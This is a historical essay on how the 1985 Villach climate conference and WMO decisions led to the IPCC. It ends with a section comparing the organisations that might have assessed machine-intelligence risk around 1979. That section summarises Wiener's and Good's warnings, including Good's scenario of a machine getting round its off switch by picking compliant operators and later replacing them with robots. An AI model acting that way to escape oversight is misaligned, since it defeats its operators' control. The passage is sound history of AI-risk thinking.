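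Franz tests this by comparing the findings with earlier assessments. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The 1980 Villach meeting gave the same range, as did the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1983. Experts had also agreed for several years that people were causing the increase in carbon dioxide. The Geneva Declaration had said so with "some confidence" in 1979, although Franz credits the 1985 assessment and conference with saying it first.

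People who attended the 1980 meeting remember it much as others remember the 1985 conference. Peter Liss, a chemical oceanographer, told the International Science Council that 1980 was when the scientists "convinced themselves that this was serious". According to All Our Yesterdays, Tom Wigley of the Climatic Research Unit, who had helped review the findings in 1983, told the journalist Fred Pearce that the 1985 conference was a "waffly non-event" with a grossly exaggerated influence.

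The science had still improved. The carbon cycle was better understood, and newer models kept producing roughly the same range of warming, so researchers could report that range with more confidence. This may have made some of them readier to advise governments. But the improvement was gradual and doesn't by itself explain why the advice changed so much between 1980 and 1985.

### The effect of the other gases

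People at Villach were most excited by the finding that the other greenhouse gases were important. Bruce called the subject the conference's "biggest buzz". Veerabhadran Ramanathan and colleagues had published an influential paper on these gases in 1985, when Bolin's group had nearly finished. Jill Jäger, an environmental scientist who edited the assessment with Bolin and two others, recalled realising that large changes could come within 30 to 50 years instead of late in the next century, so the people at the meeting, or at least their children, might live to see them.

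The earlier date made waiting riskier, even though the estimates of warming had barely changed. The experts in Geneva had already observed that changing the world's energy supply would be slow, and governments might now have only 45 years to do it.

The finding also reached people who had not heard it before. Many participants were biologists, engineers and officials who did not specialise in climate but had to advise on matters such as water or farming. They were surprised at how soon the changes might come. This may be why accounts of the conference differ so much. A climate modeller like Wigley would have heard little new, while a coastal engineer might have had to rethink the assumptions behind his work.

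By 1985, scientists had known for about ten years that gases other than carbon dioxide could add to the warming, but they had not always recommended action as a result. *Changing climate*, a 1983 National Research Council study for the US government, argued that researchers and people looking for solutions should not focus on carbon dioxide alone, and suggested that countries might find it easier to agree on limits for the other gases. But it considered projections of future emissions too uncertain to support firm statements about the climate, and recommended more research rather than early restrictions on fossil fuels.

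The comparison is not exact, because the American committee did not have Ramanathan's 1985 paper, and its much stronger estimate of how much the other gases mattered could reasonably have changed some minds. Still, the committee had the basic idea two years before Villach and drew a different conclusion from it.

Part of the explanation is that science could not settle how certain people had to be before they acted. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider told the US Senate in 1988 that this was a value judgement, which depended on whether a person feared rapid climate change more than spending money on a danger that never came. He compared early action to buying insurance and said he personally favoured it. Two groups could therefore accept the same range of warming and give opposite advice without either misunderstanding the science.

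### Working without a national brief

The American committee and the Villach participants also worked for different kinds of sponsors. Congress had authorised the American study in a law about carbon-intensive fuels, and the Department of Energy was in charge of the research. Thomas Schelling, an economist who contributed to the report, said this was why the study concentrated on carbon dioxide and treated it as a problem of managing energy.

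At Villach, the sponsors asked about the whole world and all the greenhouse gases. The participants did not have to consider whether a policy suited one country's coal industry or whether its legislature would accept it. Franz considers this freedom from domestic politics an important reason for their bolder advice. However, people can more easily recommend a policy when they will not have to carry it out or defend its cost, and the Department of Energy later complained that the group was not representative enough to set the terms for international action.

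Nationally sponsored assessments were not always cautious. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) points out that the EPA published an assessment in the same year as the National Research Council and warned of potentially catastrophic consequences if climate change went unchecked. Both studies appeared under the same president. The agency and the question it asked seem to have mattered at least as much as whether the sponsor was national or international.

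The 1980 meeting is a more serious problem for the argument from sponsorship, because its experts had the same three sponsors and the same freedom but advised against a plan for carbon dioxide.

### Tolba, Bolin and the ozone convention

Some accounts give much of the credit to Tolba and Bolin, and both deserve some of it. Tolba found money for the assessment and pressed for policy advice, and Bolin led the scientific work. According to AIP, Bolin had been chosen to organise GARP less for his wide scientific knowledge than for his ability to communicate with people and inspire them. Scientists from very different fields were probably more willing to accept an assessment from someone they knew and trusted.

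Bolin and Tolba had also been involved in 1980, when Bolin chaired the meeting. There is little evidence that Bolin's role had changed by 1985, but Tolba's aims had changed because of what had just happened with ozone.

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. In a speech included in UNEP's *Facing a Distant Threat*, Tolba told the delegates negotiating it that it was unlike any earlier convention in UNEP's history, because the ozone layer protects every part of the planet. Usher, who represented UNEP in the negotiations, said the organisation had found a role as a broker of conventions and wanted to keep it. Agrawala reports that UNEP called for a climate convention in its 1985 long-range planning document.

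In a paper written for its ozone committee before June 1985, UNEP was already treating damage to the ozone layer and greenhouse warming as two results of a changing atmosphere. It was planning a conference with the EPA to present the latest findings to policymakers and economic planners. At Villach, most or all of the speakers who gave formal addresses linked climate to other environmental problems, particularly ozone depletion.

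The convention also weakened one of the American committee's main arguments. In 1983 the committee had written that a carbon dioxide strategy would work only if the major nations negotiated a global policy, and that few environmental agreements among many nations had succeeded. It listed whaling, acid rain, undersea mining and the ozone layer as problems on which even modest progress took decades. It could not see why the Soviet Union would join a carbon dioxide agreement. Schelling thought there was almost no chance that the Soviet Union, China and the United States, which held most of the world's known coal, would agree to a lasting limit on fossil fuels.

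Less than two years later, governments had a convention on ozone, one of the four problems on the committee's list. A climate convention had begun to look like something diplomats might achieve, and scientists could suggest one without seeming naive. The ozone convention was a limited success, because governments had agreed to cooperate and do research but had not yet restricted any chemical. It also followed years of work on ozone by UNEP, which had begun in the 1970s. Someone who shared the committee's doubts could also have pointed out that limits on coal and oil would be far harder to negotiate.

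All Our Yesterdays offers a variation on this explanation, in which the discovery of the ozone hole gave atmospheric scientists new credibility with politicians. The discovery probably matters more for what happened after Villach, because British scientists had reported the hole over Antarctica only in May 1985, leaving little time for it to change the field's standing by October. The convention had taken years to negotiate, and several people at Villach had followed it closely.

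### Thomas Malone's change of mind

The case of the American meteorologist Thomas Malone helps test these explanations, because he gave cautious advice and then bold advice within about a year. Malone defended the position of the 1983 report. The physicist William Nierenberg chaired the committee that wrote it, though Franz names Malone as the chair. In 1984 Malone described the uncertainties in climate science to Congress and recommended "caution not panic".

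At the end of the Villach conference, Malone said it was time to start framing a convention on greenhouse gases, climate change and energy. He expected the work to be long, tedious and sensitive. He called his new view "a reversal of a position I held a year or so ago".

He gave several reasons. He thought the most important development of the previous ten years was the finding that other gases had added about half as much warming as carbon dioxide had. He called this a surprise and said it meant serious consequences could come several decades sooner. He also cited better climate models and more attention to the effects on ecosystems. He said people increasingly recognised that many human activities could change the whole planet, and he took the ozone agreement as a sign of this recognition.

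The other gases can't have been entirely new to him, since the report he defended in 1984 had covered them. Franz therefore thinks the ozone agreement also helped persuade him. The timing fits, since governments adopted the convention after his testimony and before he spoke at Villach. The convention also addressed the doubts in the 1983 report about whether countries could agree, which better climate models could not do.

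Sponsorship alone did not change Malone's mind. He had represented ICSU rather than a government at the Villach conference of September 1983, which had the same sponsors, and he still advised Congress to be cautious the next year.

One man's remarks are limited evidence. Malone was speaking in public, at a conference where Tolba had asked for bold advice, and people do not always know what changed their minds. He also put the other gases first. The 1985 estimates may have persuaded him that the problem was urgent, while the convention persuaded him that there was a practical way to deal with it. If so, he might have needed both to change his position.

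### How much sponsorship explains

The three main cases compare as follows.

| | Villach, 1980 | National Research Council, 1983 | Villach, 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | WMO, ICSU and UNEP | US government | WMO, ICSU and UNEP |
| Gases considered | Mainly carbon dioxide | Carbon dioxide and, more briefly, others | All the main greenhouse gases |
| Ozone convention in place | No | No | Yes |
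| Advice | Research; too early for a plan | Research; no early limits on fossil fuels | Policy changes and possibly a convention |

International sponsorship alone cannot have produced the bold advice of 1985, because the cautious 1980 case had it too. Awareness of the other gases was not enough either, because the American committee had it in 1983 and was still cautious. The ozone convention is the only item in the table that was present in 1985 and missing from both earlier cases.

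This doesn't prove that the convention was decisive, because there are only three cases and other things changed too. The evidence on the other gases became much stronger, the sponsors asked more directly for policy advice, and different people took part. Some of these changes were connected, since Tolba's request for policy advice came partly from his success with ozone. Without picking a single cause, Franz concludes that scientists gave new emphasis to facts they mostly knew already, in an unusual international group, at a time when environmental agreements seemed more achievable.

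Sponsorship let the experts give the advice they thought right without asking a national agency, and their advice was cautious in one year and bold in another. It also gave them organisations to which they could address their requests. The participants at Villach asked the three sponsors, which had just organised one international assessment, to organise them regularly. A national committee could have recommended the same thing, but it would still have had to find someone to organise the assessments.

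In 1980 the sponsors had also arranged for experts to look at the question again. The IPCC wrote that the three bodies' joint work "reached a decision stage" at Villach in 1985, though the sponsors had not planned that decision. When governments adopted the ozone convention in March 1985, Bolin's group had been working for nearly three years, and the conference was seven months away.

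## The World Meteorological Congress of 1987 and the decision for an intergovernmental panel

Participants at Villach in 1985 wanted governments to act on their findings, but the conference's leaders did little to publicise them. James Bruce, the chairman, told Franz that WMO and UNEP used the report mainly as an internal document. Over the next three years, the report reached governments largely through meetings of organisations they already belonged to.

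### The advisory group and a letter to Washington

The sponsors acted quickly on one request and in July 1986 set up a small task force, the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, with two experts nominated by each sponsor. Bert Bolin, one of its six members, recalled that it had "no money and no muscle". Agrawala adds that it had no specific mandate and did not have to report even to the sponsors' governing bodies. Another member, Gordon Goodman, raised money from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, an American charity, for two workshops in the autumn of 1987, at Villach and at Bellagio in Italy.

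Tolba wanted a climate convention and did not wait for the advisory group. After the 1985 conference he wrote to George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, urging the United States to act. He had good reason to start with the United States, which emitted more greenhouse gases and gave the UN system more money than any other country, and had the most experience of assessing climate science.

During 1986 the National Climate Program Policy Board, a board of federal agencies, discussed Tolba's letter but could not agree on an answer. The EPA and the State Department liked the idea of a convention but wanted governments to help settle the disputed science first. The White House thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive policies. The Department of Energy argued that the Villach report could not justify a convention because government officials had not prepared it.

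Agrawala suspects that the department also resented a competitor. The department had been working on its own climate assessment while Bolin's group was writing the one for Villach, and both wanted many of the same scientists. Its officials had tried to promote their assessment at the 1985 conference, with limited success.

The agencies compromised by recommending an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. This gave the Department of Energy the official experts it wanted and the White House more time. The EPA and the State Department could hope that governments would be more willing to negotiate if they had taken part in an assessment.

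### The decisions of May and June 1987

The Tenth World Meteorological Congress met in Geneva from 4 to 28 May 1987, according to the United Nations' *World Meteorological Organization (WMO)* (1987). WMO held a Congress every four years, so nobody had to persuade governments to hold a special meeting about Villach. The American position had already reached WMO's secretariat and helped shape the resolution on climate.

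Zillman reports that the delegates considered the Villach findings together with an advance briefing from the World Commission on Environment and Development. The UN had created this commission in 1983 under the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland to study how countries could develop without ruining their environment. Many delegations asked WMO for authoritative information on how people were changing the climate.

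Congress agreed with the Villach participants that scientists should assess the subject periodically. But it wanted the assessments done under the overall guidance of governments, not solely by scientists serving in a personal capacity. The word "solely" left room for independent scientists to do much of the work, though they would no longer answer only to one another and to the organisations that had invited them.

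Congress left the details to WMO's Executive Council, formerly its Executive Committee. Agrawala says the council met a week later and asked WMO's Secretary-General to set up an intergovernmental mechanism in coordination with Tolba. The mechanism was to carry out internationally coordinated assessments of the size, timing and possible effects of climate change.

UNEP's member governments took up the matter almost at once. On 17 June, the Governing Council's decision *Global climate change* (1987) urged Tolba to respond positively to WMO. The decision attributes the request for an intergovernmental mechanism to Congress itself and adds that WMO was to consult governments before setting it up. The council still wanted to use the Advisory Group's work, and asked Tolba to report on possible responses to climate change in the light of the group's findings.

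### From a mechanism to a panel

American officials did much of the design work over the following months. Alan Hecht, Bo Döös and others at the National Climate Program Office made one proposal. Döös, who had once directed the World Climate Programme, suggested a panel like the one governments had used to supervise GARP's global experiment in the 1970s. The US government never formally sent its plan to WMO, partly because its permanent representative there opposed the idea. WMO therefore took the lead and discussed the plan with UNEP. On 25 March 1988 its Secretary-General, Godwin Obasi, wrote to member governments to ask whether they wished to be represented on an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

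The 1987 mechanism was to study climate change and its effects, but not what to do about them. N. Sundararaman, an American official on loan to WMO, argued for a broader assessment, like a US study of the atmosphere he had worked on in the early 1970s. By June 1988 the Executive Council wanted the panel to formulate "realistic response strategies" as well.

That month, the WMO council's *Res. 4 (EC-XL)* (1988) made the choice of representatives the "sole prerogative of sovereign governments". The council recommended that governments send people of the highest possible rank who knew about science, the environment and related policy. A representative from a weather service should preferably have the rank of the country's permanent representative to WMO. The panel was to report to the governing bodies of WMO and UNEP.

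Accounts differ on when WMO created the panel. Skodvin's *Origin and Design* dates it to the Executive Council's decision of 1987, but the council did not agree to a panel of that name until 1988. The earlier date is more useful for explaining why the panel was intergovernmental, because WMO had settled that point by June 1987.

Thirty-five governments sent representatives to the panel's first session in Geneva, from 9 to 11 November 1988. They elected Bolin chairman and, at Tolba's suggestion, divided the work among three groups. Britain chaired the group on science, the Soviet Union the one on impacts and the United States the one on responses, as diplomats had agreed beforehand. ICSU did not join WMO and UNEP as a sponsor this time. Agrawala says ICSU was more interested in research than in policy, and as a non-governmental body it was an awkward sponsor for an intergovernmental one.

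### Did governments take control?

On one reading, governments created the panel to rein in experts who had gone too far. Peter Usher of UNEP told Franz that governments distrusted the Advisory Group, thought its membership was too narrow and preferred a forum with their own scientists. Skodvin thinks the United States probably also wanted more control over any decision to limit climate change. No other political body was dealing with that question in 1988, and the United States chaired the group that would discuss it. It reportedly used that position to argue that its domestic efforts were working and that further action was not urgent.

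An American official later admitted to something like this motive. Michael Oppenheimer, an atmospheric scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, had helped organise the workshops of 1987. In *How the IPCC Got Started*, he describes a letter he received a few years afterwards from William Nitze of the State Department. Nitze wrote that the US government had seen the panel partly as a way to keep activist scientists like Oppenheimer from controlling the policy agenda. Nitze was well placed to know, since he had attended the first meeting of the panel's bureau, its steering committee, with the American delegation.

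The letter is better evidence about 1988 than about the original decision, because the workshops began in September 1987, after Congress and the Executive Council had chosen an intergovernmental assessment. American officials may have worried earlier about the Advisory Group's direction, but in 1986 they were arguing mainly about Tolba's letter and the Villach report, which was fairly restrained and had proposed no limit on emissions.

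The workshop participants did go further, proposing that the world keep warming below 0.1 °C per decade and estimating that this could require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by up to 66 per cent. They based the limit largely on how fast certain trees could migrate to cooler places. Agrawala objects that such evidence could not establish one safe limit for all ecosystems and societies, and that it was not for scientists to decide how much warming to tolerate. If he is right, governments had a legitimate reason to want a part in the process, whatever their other motives.

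### The price of being heard

The other reading is that governments would not have listened to an assessment in which they had no part. In the mid-1980s Stephen Schneider asked Bolin whether yet another assessment was worth the scientists' time. According to Skodvin, Bolin answered that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had not participated.

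The experts at Villach came mostly from rich countries and could not commit any government. This had mattered less for the ozone layer and acid rain, because influential governments supported conventions on both before the negotiations began. A climate convention had no such backing in 1985. Agrawala thinks that the science was probably strong enough for at least a basic climate convention after Villach, but that governments were not ready to sign one.

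Jean Ripert, who chaired the later negotiations for a climate convention, told Agrawala that the panel's intergovernmental form had helped to educate many government officials about the problem and make them more willing to negotiate. He considered this key to the signing of the convention in 1992. His account does not show that the American agencies had this result in mind in 1986.

Official membership also helped poorer countries less at first than Bolin had hoped. In February 1989 the bureau was still looking for ways to involve more experts from these countries. Obasi said the main obstacle was a lack of money, not a lack of interest. Canada offered to support one representative from the Caribbean, and the Netherlands offered to support one from Indonesia.

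The two readings are compatible because the officials who backed the panel wanted different things from it. The White House could accept it as a way to postpone a convention, and the State Department could accept it as a way to prepare for one. Neither would have had the same reason to support a second Villach conference, whose sponsors would again have chosen the participants and left them free to recommend what they liked.

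In 1990 the panel reported that human activity was likely to cause unprecedented warming. Oppenheimer guesses that the Reagan administration had expected scientists to take years to reach a conclusion and then to express it obscurely. If the White House did expect the panel to play down the problem, it miscalculated. Governments could control the panel's membership and procedure, but that did not guarantee them a reassuring answer. The arrangement also had a drawback for the scientists, since many people came to regard the panel's summaries as political bargains.

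### Other reasons for political attention

Climate received much more public attention in 1988 than in 1985, and people have credited several events with the panel's creation. Some of these events came after the original decision, so they could not have caused it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1985 | Villach conference |
| 1986 | US agencies discuss Tolba's letter |
| May–June 1987 | WMO chooses an intergovernmental assessment |
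| September 1987 | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer |
| September–November 1987 | Workshops at Villach and Bellagio |
| March 1988 | WMO invites governments to join a panel |
| 7–16 June 1988 | WMO's Executive Council agrees to establish the IPCC |
| 27–30 June 1988 | Toronto conference |
| November 1988 | First session of the IPCC |

The Brundtland Commission has the best claim, because delegates heard its conclusions at the Congress of 1987. But Franz finds that its account of climate change came almost entirely from Villach. Several people in the field told her that Goodman, of the Advisory Group, had drafted those passages. The delegates therefore heard much of the same evidence twice, the second time with the backing of a prominent political commission. Publishers had reprinted the commission's report 12 times by the end of 1989, so it took the Villach findings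 to many people who would not have read a WMO document.

Success with the Vienna Convention had prompted Tolba's letter, but the ozone negotiations had also made some governments wary of him. Agrawala says that Tolba had alienated close American allies in Latin America, and that both WMO and the United States reportedly wanted to stop him from dominating climate as he had ozone. This was one reason the panel had two sponsors, although WMO also needed UNEP's knowledge of subjects outside meteorology. The Montreal Protocol, which restricted ozone-destroying chemicals, came too late to affect the choice of an intergovernmental assessment.

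The Toronto conference brought together 341 delegates from 46 countries, including politicians, scientists, business people and environmental campaigners. They called for carbon dioxide emissions to be cut by about 20 per cent from 1988 levels by 2005. The United States had just had a severe heatwave, and so many journalists came that the organisers had to add press rooms. In 1989 Oppenheimer wrote that the conference had given impetus to the panel's formation. Agrawala rejects this because WMO had made the basic decision a year before the conference. The delegates also knew that the panel was planned, since they called for support for it.

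The publicity may still have led governments to take the panel more seriously once it existed. On 6 December 1988 the UN General Assembly endorsed the panel in a resolution that grew out of a proposal by Malta. The Assembly asked the heads of WMO and UNEP to use the panel to review climate science, impacts and possible responses, and to identify elements for a future convention. It is hard to know whether the Assembly would have asked for as much without that summer's heat.

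### How far Villach shaped the debate

Franz concludes that the late-1980s debate about how to respond to climate change "bore little resemblance" to the conclusions reached at Villach. In 1985 the problem had seemed urgent because gases other than carbon dioxide were important, but discussion afterwards mostly returned to carbon dioxide and fossil fuels. She notes that no coalitions of cattle ranchers or rice farmers appeared, although cattle and rice farming both produce methane.

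The target adopted in Toronto also had little to do with earlier assessments. A background paper gave delegates the scientists' conclusions from the workshops, but the 20 per cent figure was far below the cuts the workshops had considered. Franz thinks the figure probably came from the conference's energy group and environmental organisations together. The energy group calculated that the world could achieve half the cut through greater efficiency and half by changing its energy sources.

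Franz attributes what influence Villach had to its promoters and its international make-up, and in the United States also to the Department of Energy's complaints, which drew attention to it. This is a convincing account of the public debate, but Villach influenced the institutions more directly. The World Meteorological Congress took up the participants' request for periodic assessments and changed the terms on which scientists would carry them out.

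### Who controlled the answer

WMO could make that change because states had already given it the authority to organise such work. Congress met 19 months after the Villach conference, and the Executive Council could follow up Congress's decision the next week and again the next year. The Advisory Group had the same sponsors and some of the same scientists, but nobody had arranged for it to put its conclusions to governments for a decision.

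The panel's bureau first met at WMO's headquarters on 6 and 7 February 1989. According to IPCC (1989), all 15 member countries were present, and ICSU sent an observer. The panel had a secretariat and a trust fund. The fund depended on voluntary contributions, and Tolba asked for more. The United States had contributed $50,000, and at the meeting it pledged another $10,000 for experts from developing countries.

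Scientists kept a large role in the work. Fifty scientists from 20 countries had helped plan the report on climate science, which would draw on existing assessments. But the bureau agreed that each working group would approve its own report and that Bolin would then combine the summaries into a draft for the whole panel to approve. The Villach participants had settled the wording of their statement among themselves, whereas the panel's first assessment needed the agreement of government representatives, who approved it at Sundsvall, Sweden, in August 1990 after long and difficult negotiations.

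## The bodies open to machine-intelligence concerns in 1979

When WMO's member states created the World Climate Programme in 1979, a few scientists had been warning for about twenty years that machines able to outthink people might escape human control or do great harm. They published in respected journals, and the general press covered the subject, but no organisation seems to have worked on it regularly. Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good gave two of the best-known warnings but wanted others to respond differently.

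### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines could overcome some of their designers' limitations and become dangerous as a result. He worried about their speed as much as their cleverness. A machine might finish a task long before anyone understood its methods, so people could criticise them only when it was too late to intervene.

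Wiener's main evidence was a checkers program developed at IBM. The program chose its moves by weighting features of a position, such as the number of pieces each side had and how freely they could move. From time to time it stopped playing and used the record of earlier games to work out which weights fitted best with winning. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play it was clearly better than its programmer, though he admitted that it was clumsy at finishing off an opponent.

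Wiener then imagined a learning machine in charge of a "push-button war". Its designers would have to train it on war games, because fighting enough real wars for it to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation. His more ordinary example, in which the harm also came from what people left out of the machine's instructions, was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner could go bankrupt before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

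Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces his main argument. He said a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's own or follow from them by the programmer's rules.

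This is a good answer to anyone who thinks computers have desires, but Wiener's examples don't depend on desires. The bottle factory example requires only an incomplete instruction. Samuel accepted that a machine could derive further aims from its programmer's, and Wiener feared that nobody could follow the derivation in time. Samuel did know the checkers program better than Wiener did, though. The program was weak evidence about a machine that could run a war, because it could consider only a rigid set of features, as Wiener himself conceded.

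Neither side changed its position much afterwards. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, praised one of Wiener's earlier papers as level-headed, partly because Wiener had seen no great harm in computers when he wrote it. Samuel said Wiener later developed an "obsession" with the dangers of automation, and thought recent progress would only have made that obsession worse.

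Wiener's article came from a lecture he gave in December 1959 to an American Association for the Advancement of Science committee on the use of science to promote human welfare. The committee was a suitable audience for a request, but in the article Wiener did not ask it, or anyone else, to follow up. He ended by advising individual scientists to keep checking whether their work served human ends and to use their imagination to foresee where new powers might lead.

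He seems to have relied on publicity by choice. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) quotes his autobiography, where he recalls deciding to give up secrecy about his work for "the greatest publicity". He had also considered trade unions, which had an obvious interest in automation. Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reprints a passage in which he says he found union officials totally unprepared for the larger political and economic questions automation raised.

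The subject did get publicity. In October 1964 *Fortune* ran a long feature, *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), which opened with the ancient fear that people's own devices might overwhelm them. Readers could find the question interesting, but none of them was responsible for answering it.

### Good's proposal for an association

Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, wanted people to build a very intelligent machine. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, usually dated to 1965) begins with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

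Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

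That condition is the paper's warning, and it takes up very little of the text. Most of the ten headings concern meaning, memory and how a machine might imitate groups of brain cells, and none concerns control or safety. Good based the paper on talks at a biocommunications conference in Los Angeles in 1962 and a meeting of electrical engineers in 1963, according to a footnote quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. People at such meetings could comment on the machine's design, but they weren't there to decide who should supervise it.

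Good (1962) had also argued that the usual reassurance, that a computer does only what its programmer tells it to, was becoming less convincing. Computers had started to prove elementary theorems, and some of their proofs were better than those the programmers would have thought of.

Good made his most practical suggestion in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), where he predicted an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and proposed starting an association to deal with the dangers. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, quotes his hope that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980.

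Good also explained why an off switch would not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well and choose older men who were not worried about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. He wrote that people therefore had to watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

An association of this kind might have sponsored regular meetings. But Good doesn't seem to have named anyone to start or fund it, and there is no sign that it existed by 1979. He had published the idea in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*. The Stockholm conference brought together people worried about the environment two years later, but there was no comparable meeting where Good's readers could take his proposal.

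### A government review of AI

Governments could commission a review of AI, as Britain did in 1972. The Science Research Council, the main funder of scientific research at British universities, was receiving more and more applications for AI projects. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, wanted an independent opinion from outside the field, so he asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, to write the review.

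Lighthill spent two months reading and consulting about fifty people for *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972), including John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two leading American researchers, and a "J. Good" who may have been I. J. Good. The council published the result in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) with comments by four other scientists, so specialists had a chance to answer him in print.

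Lighthill divided AI into three parts. The first aimed to automate practical tasks such as recognising speech or assembling products, and the second used computers to study the brain and nervous system. He thought the work in both was respectable but disappointing. The third part, which he called "building robots", was supposed to connect the other two, and he thought it had largely failed. His term "robots" included programs that played games or moved imaginary blocks around a table.

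Lighthill blamed much of the disappointment on what he called the combinatorial explosion. As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine its items grows far faster, so a more powerful computer soon makes little difference. Programs did well when people had supplied detailed knowledge of one narrow subject. He expected the field to split up over the next 25 years, with each part moving closer to the subject where it was useful.

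Respected scientists had also written to tell Lighthill that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000, and at least one of them considered AI a step in evolution. Lighthill thought these forecasts overconfident and tested them against chess. After about 25 years of work, the best programs played like an experienced amateur at an English county club, and masters beat them easily. He attributed the intelligence in their play to the people who had worked out how to evaluate a position. The computer contributed speed, reliability and what he called "biddability". A general-purpose program seemed to him "as remote as ever".

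That was a fair way to test the forecasts, but Lighthill did not discuss what would follow if his correspondents turned out to be right. He also refused to speculate about anything after 2000, because he thought it too uncertain to guide decisions on research. This made sense for a council deciding which grants to award, but a review of dangers would have needed to cover a longer period. The experts at the 1979 World Climate Conference considered effects that might become significant only towards the middle of the twenty-first century.

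Lighthill came close to Wiener's concern once. When he described programs that might one day help with industrial and economic planning, he admitted that it would always be seriously difficult to show that their plans must be acceptable. He didn't pursue the point, and the council hadn't asked him about it. McCarthy explained in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the report was meant to help the council decide requests for money.

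The case shows that a review needed someone in government with a reason to ask for it, but not an international organisation or much time. The council had a reason to ask whether AI research was worth funding, since it was already funding some. If Flowers had asked about dangers instead, Lighthill would probably have given a reassuring answer, based on his opinion of the programs.

### Who could have hosted a regular assessment?

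AI researchers did have an international meeting, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), which took place every two years. The first was held in Washington in May 1969 (Nilsson, 2013, *Conferences, Books, and Funding*). Donald Walker of the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, and Alistair Holden of the University of Washington organised it, and sixteen technical societies sponsored it. According to IJCAI, the non-profit corporation behind the conferences was founded the same year for scientific and educational purposes.

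*Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (1973) records that IJCAI held three sessions that year on funding, applications and impact. One paper reported a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey in several rounds and see one another's answers between rounds. The study asked which uses of AI were plausible and what effects they might have. So people in the field were willing to discuss the consequences of AI, but IJCAI had no obvious way to put their conclusions to governments and no staff to work on them in the two years between conferences.

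The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) was too new to take up concerns about machine intelligence. Reddy (2005), in *The Origins of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that its founders had to decide what to call it, how to finance it, who would run it and what it would do. It had not yet held a conference in 1979. AAAI lists Allen Newell as president for 1979–80 and a new president every year until 1985, so a president who wanted to start a long assessment would have had to leave most of it to successors. AAAI did convene a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008–09, nearly thirty years after its founding.

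The International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP) looked more like one of the climate sponsors. IFIP TC12's *Brief History* says that UNESCO founded IFIP in 1960 as an international, independent and apolitical organisation. It worked through technical committees, which could continue work on a subject between conferences, and its connection with UNESCO might have led governments to listen to it. But it did not set up a committee on AI until 1989, so anyone who brought Good's proposal to it in 1979 would first have had to persuade it to take on AI.

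State research funders had the most to offer. Britain's Science Research Council had a budget, permanent boards and a direct connection to government. The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) paid for AI research. Lighthill mentions a £40 million Japanese government programme to automate factory assembly. These funders could easily have afforded a small study of risks, but they supported AI because they wanted it to work, and each served one country.

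Researchers who depended on such funders also had a reason to keep quiet. Lighthill thought that scientists funded by military and similar agencies often avoided public disagreement in the hope of getting more money for science as a whole. If he was right, a researcher who said the work might be dangerous risked annoying colleagues as well as the funder.

Another possible host was IIASA, the institute near Vienna where climate scientists held their planning workshop in April 1978. That same year Hatvany, a computer specialist at the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, wrote a scenario of how computers might affect management, organisation and society, to help IIASA plan its research. The institute had staff and members from both sides of the Cold War, and it was already thinking about computers. But Hatvany's subject was quite different from machines that escape control, and IIASA had been reluctant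 to make even climate a major programme.

| Possible host in 1979 | Money | Staff between meetings | Interest in risk | Access to governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJCAI | Support from technical societies | Probably volunteers | Sessions on the impact of AI in 1973 | No regular channel |
| AAAI | Founders still arranging it | Founders still arranging it | No sign of any yet | No regular channel |
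| IFIP | Its own funds, amount unclear | Technical committees, none on AI | No AI committee to take it up | Possibly through UNESCO |
| National research funders | Recurring state budgets | Yes | Mostly in whether research would succeed | Direct, but to one government each |
| IIASA | Its own research budget | Yes | In computers' effects on organisations | Through its national members |

The table slightly overstates the gap, because WMO would not have scored well on interest in risk either in a similar table for climate in 1970. Most of its members cared about forecasts, and they became interested in climate because of drought and hunger. A crisis or an influential member can push an organisation to take an interest. WMO could then act quickly because it already had the money, staff and delegates, which IJCAI would still have had to find.

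### Why weather services needed an organisation

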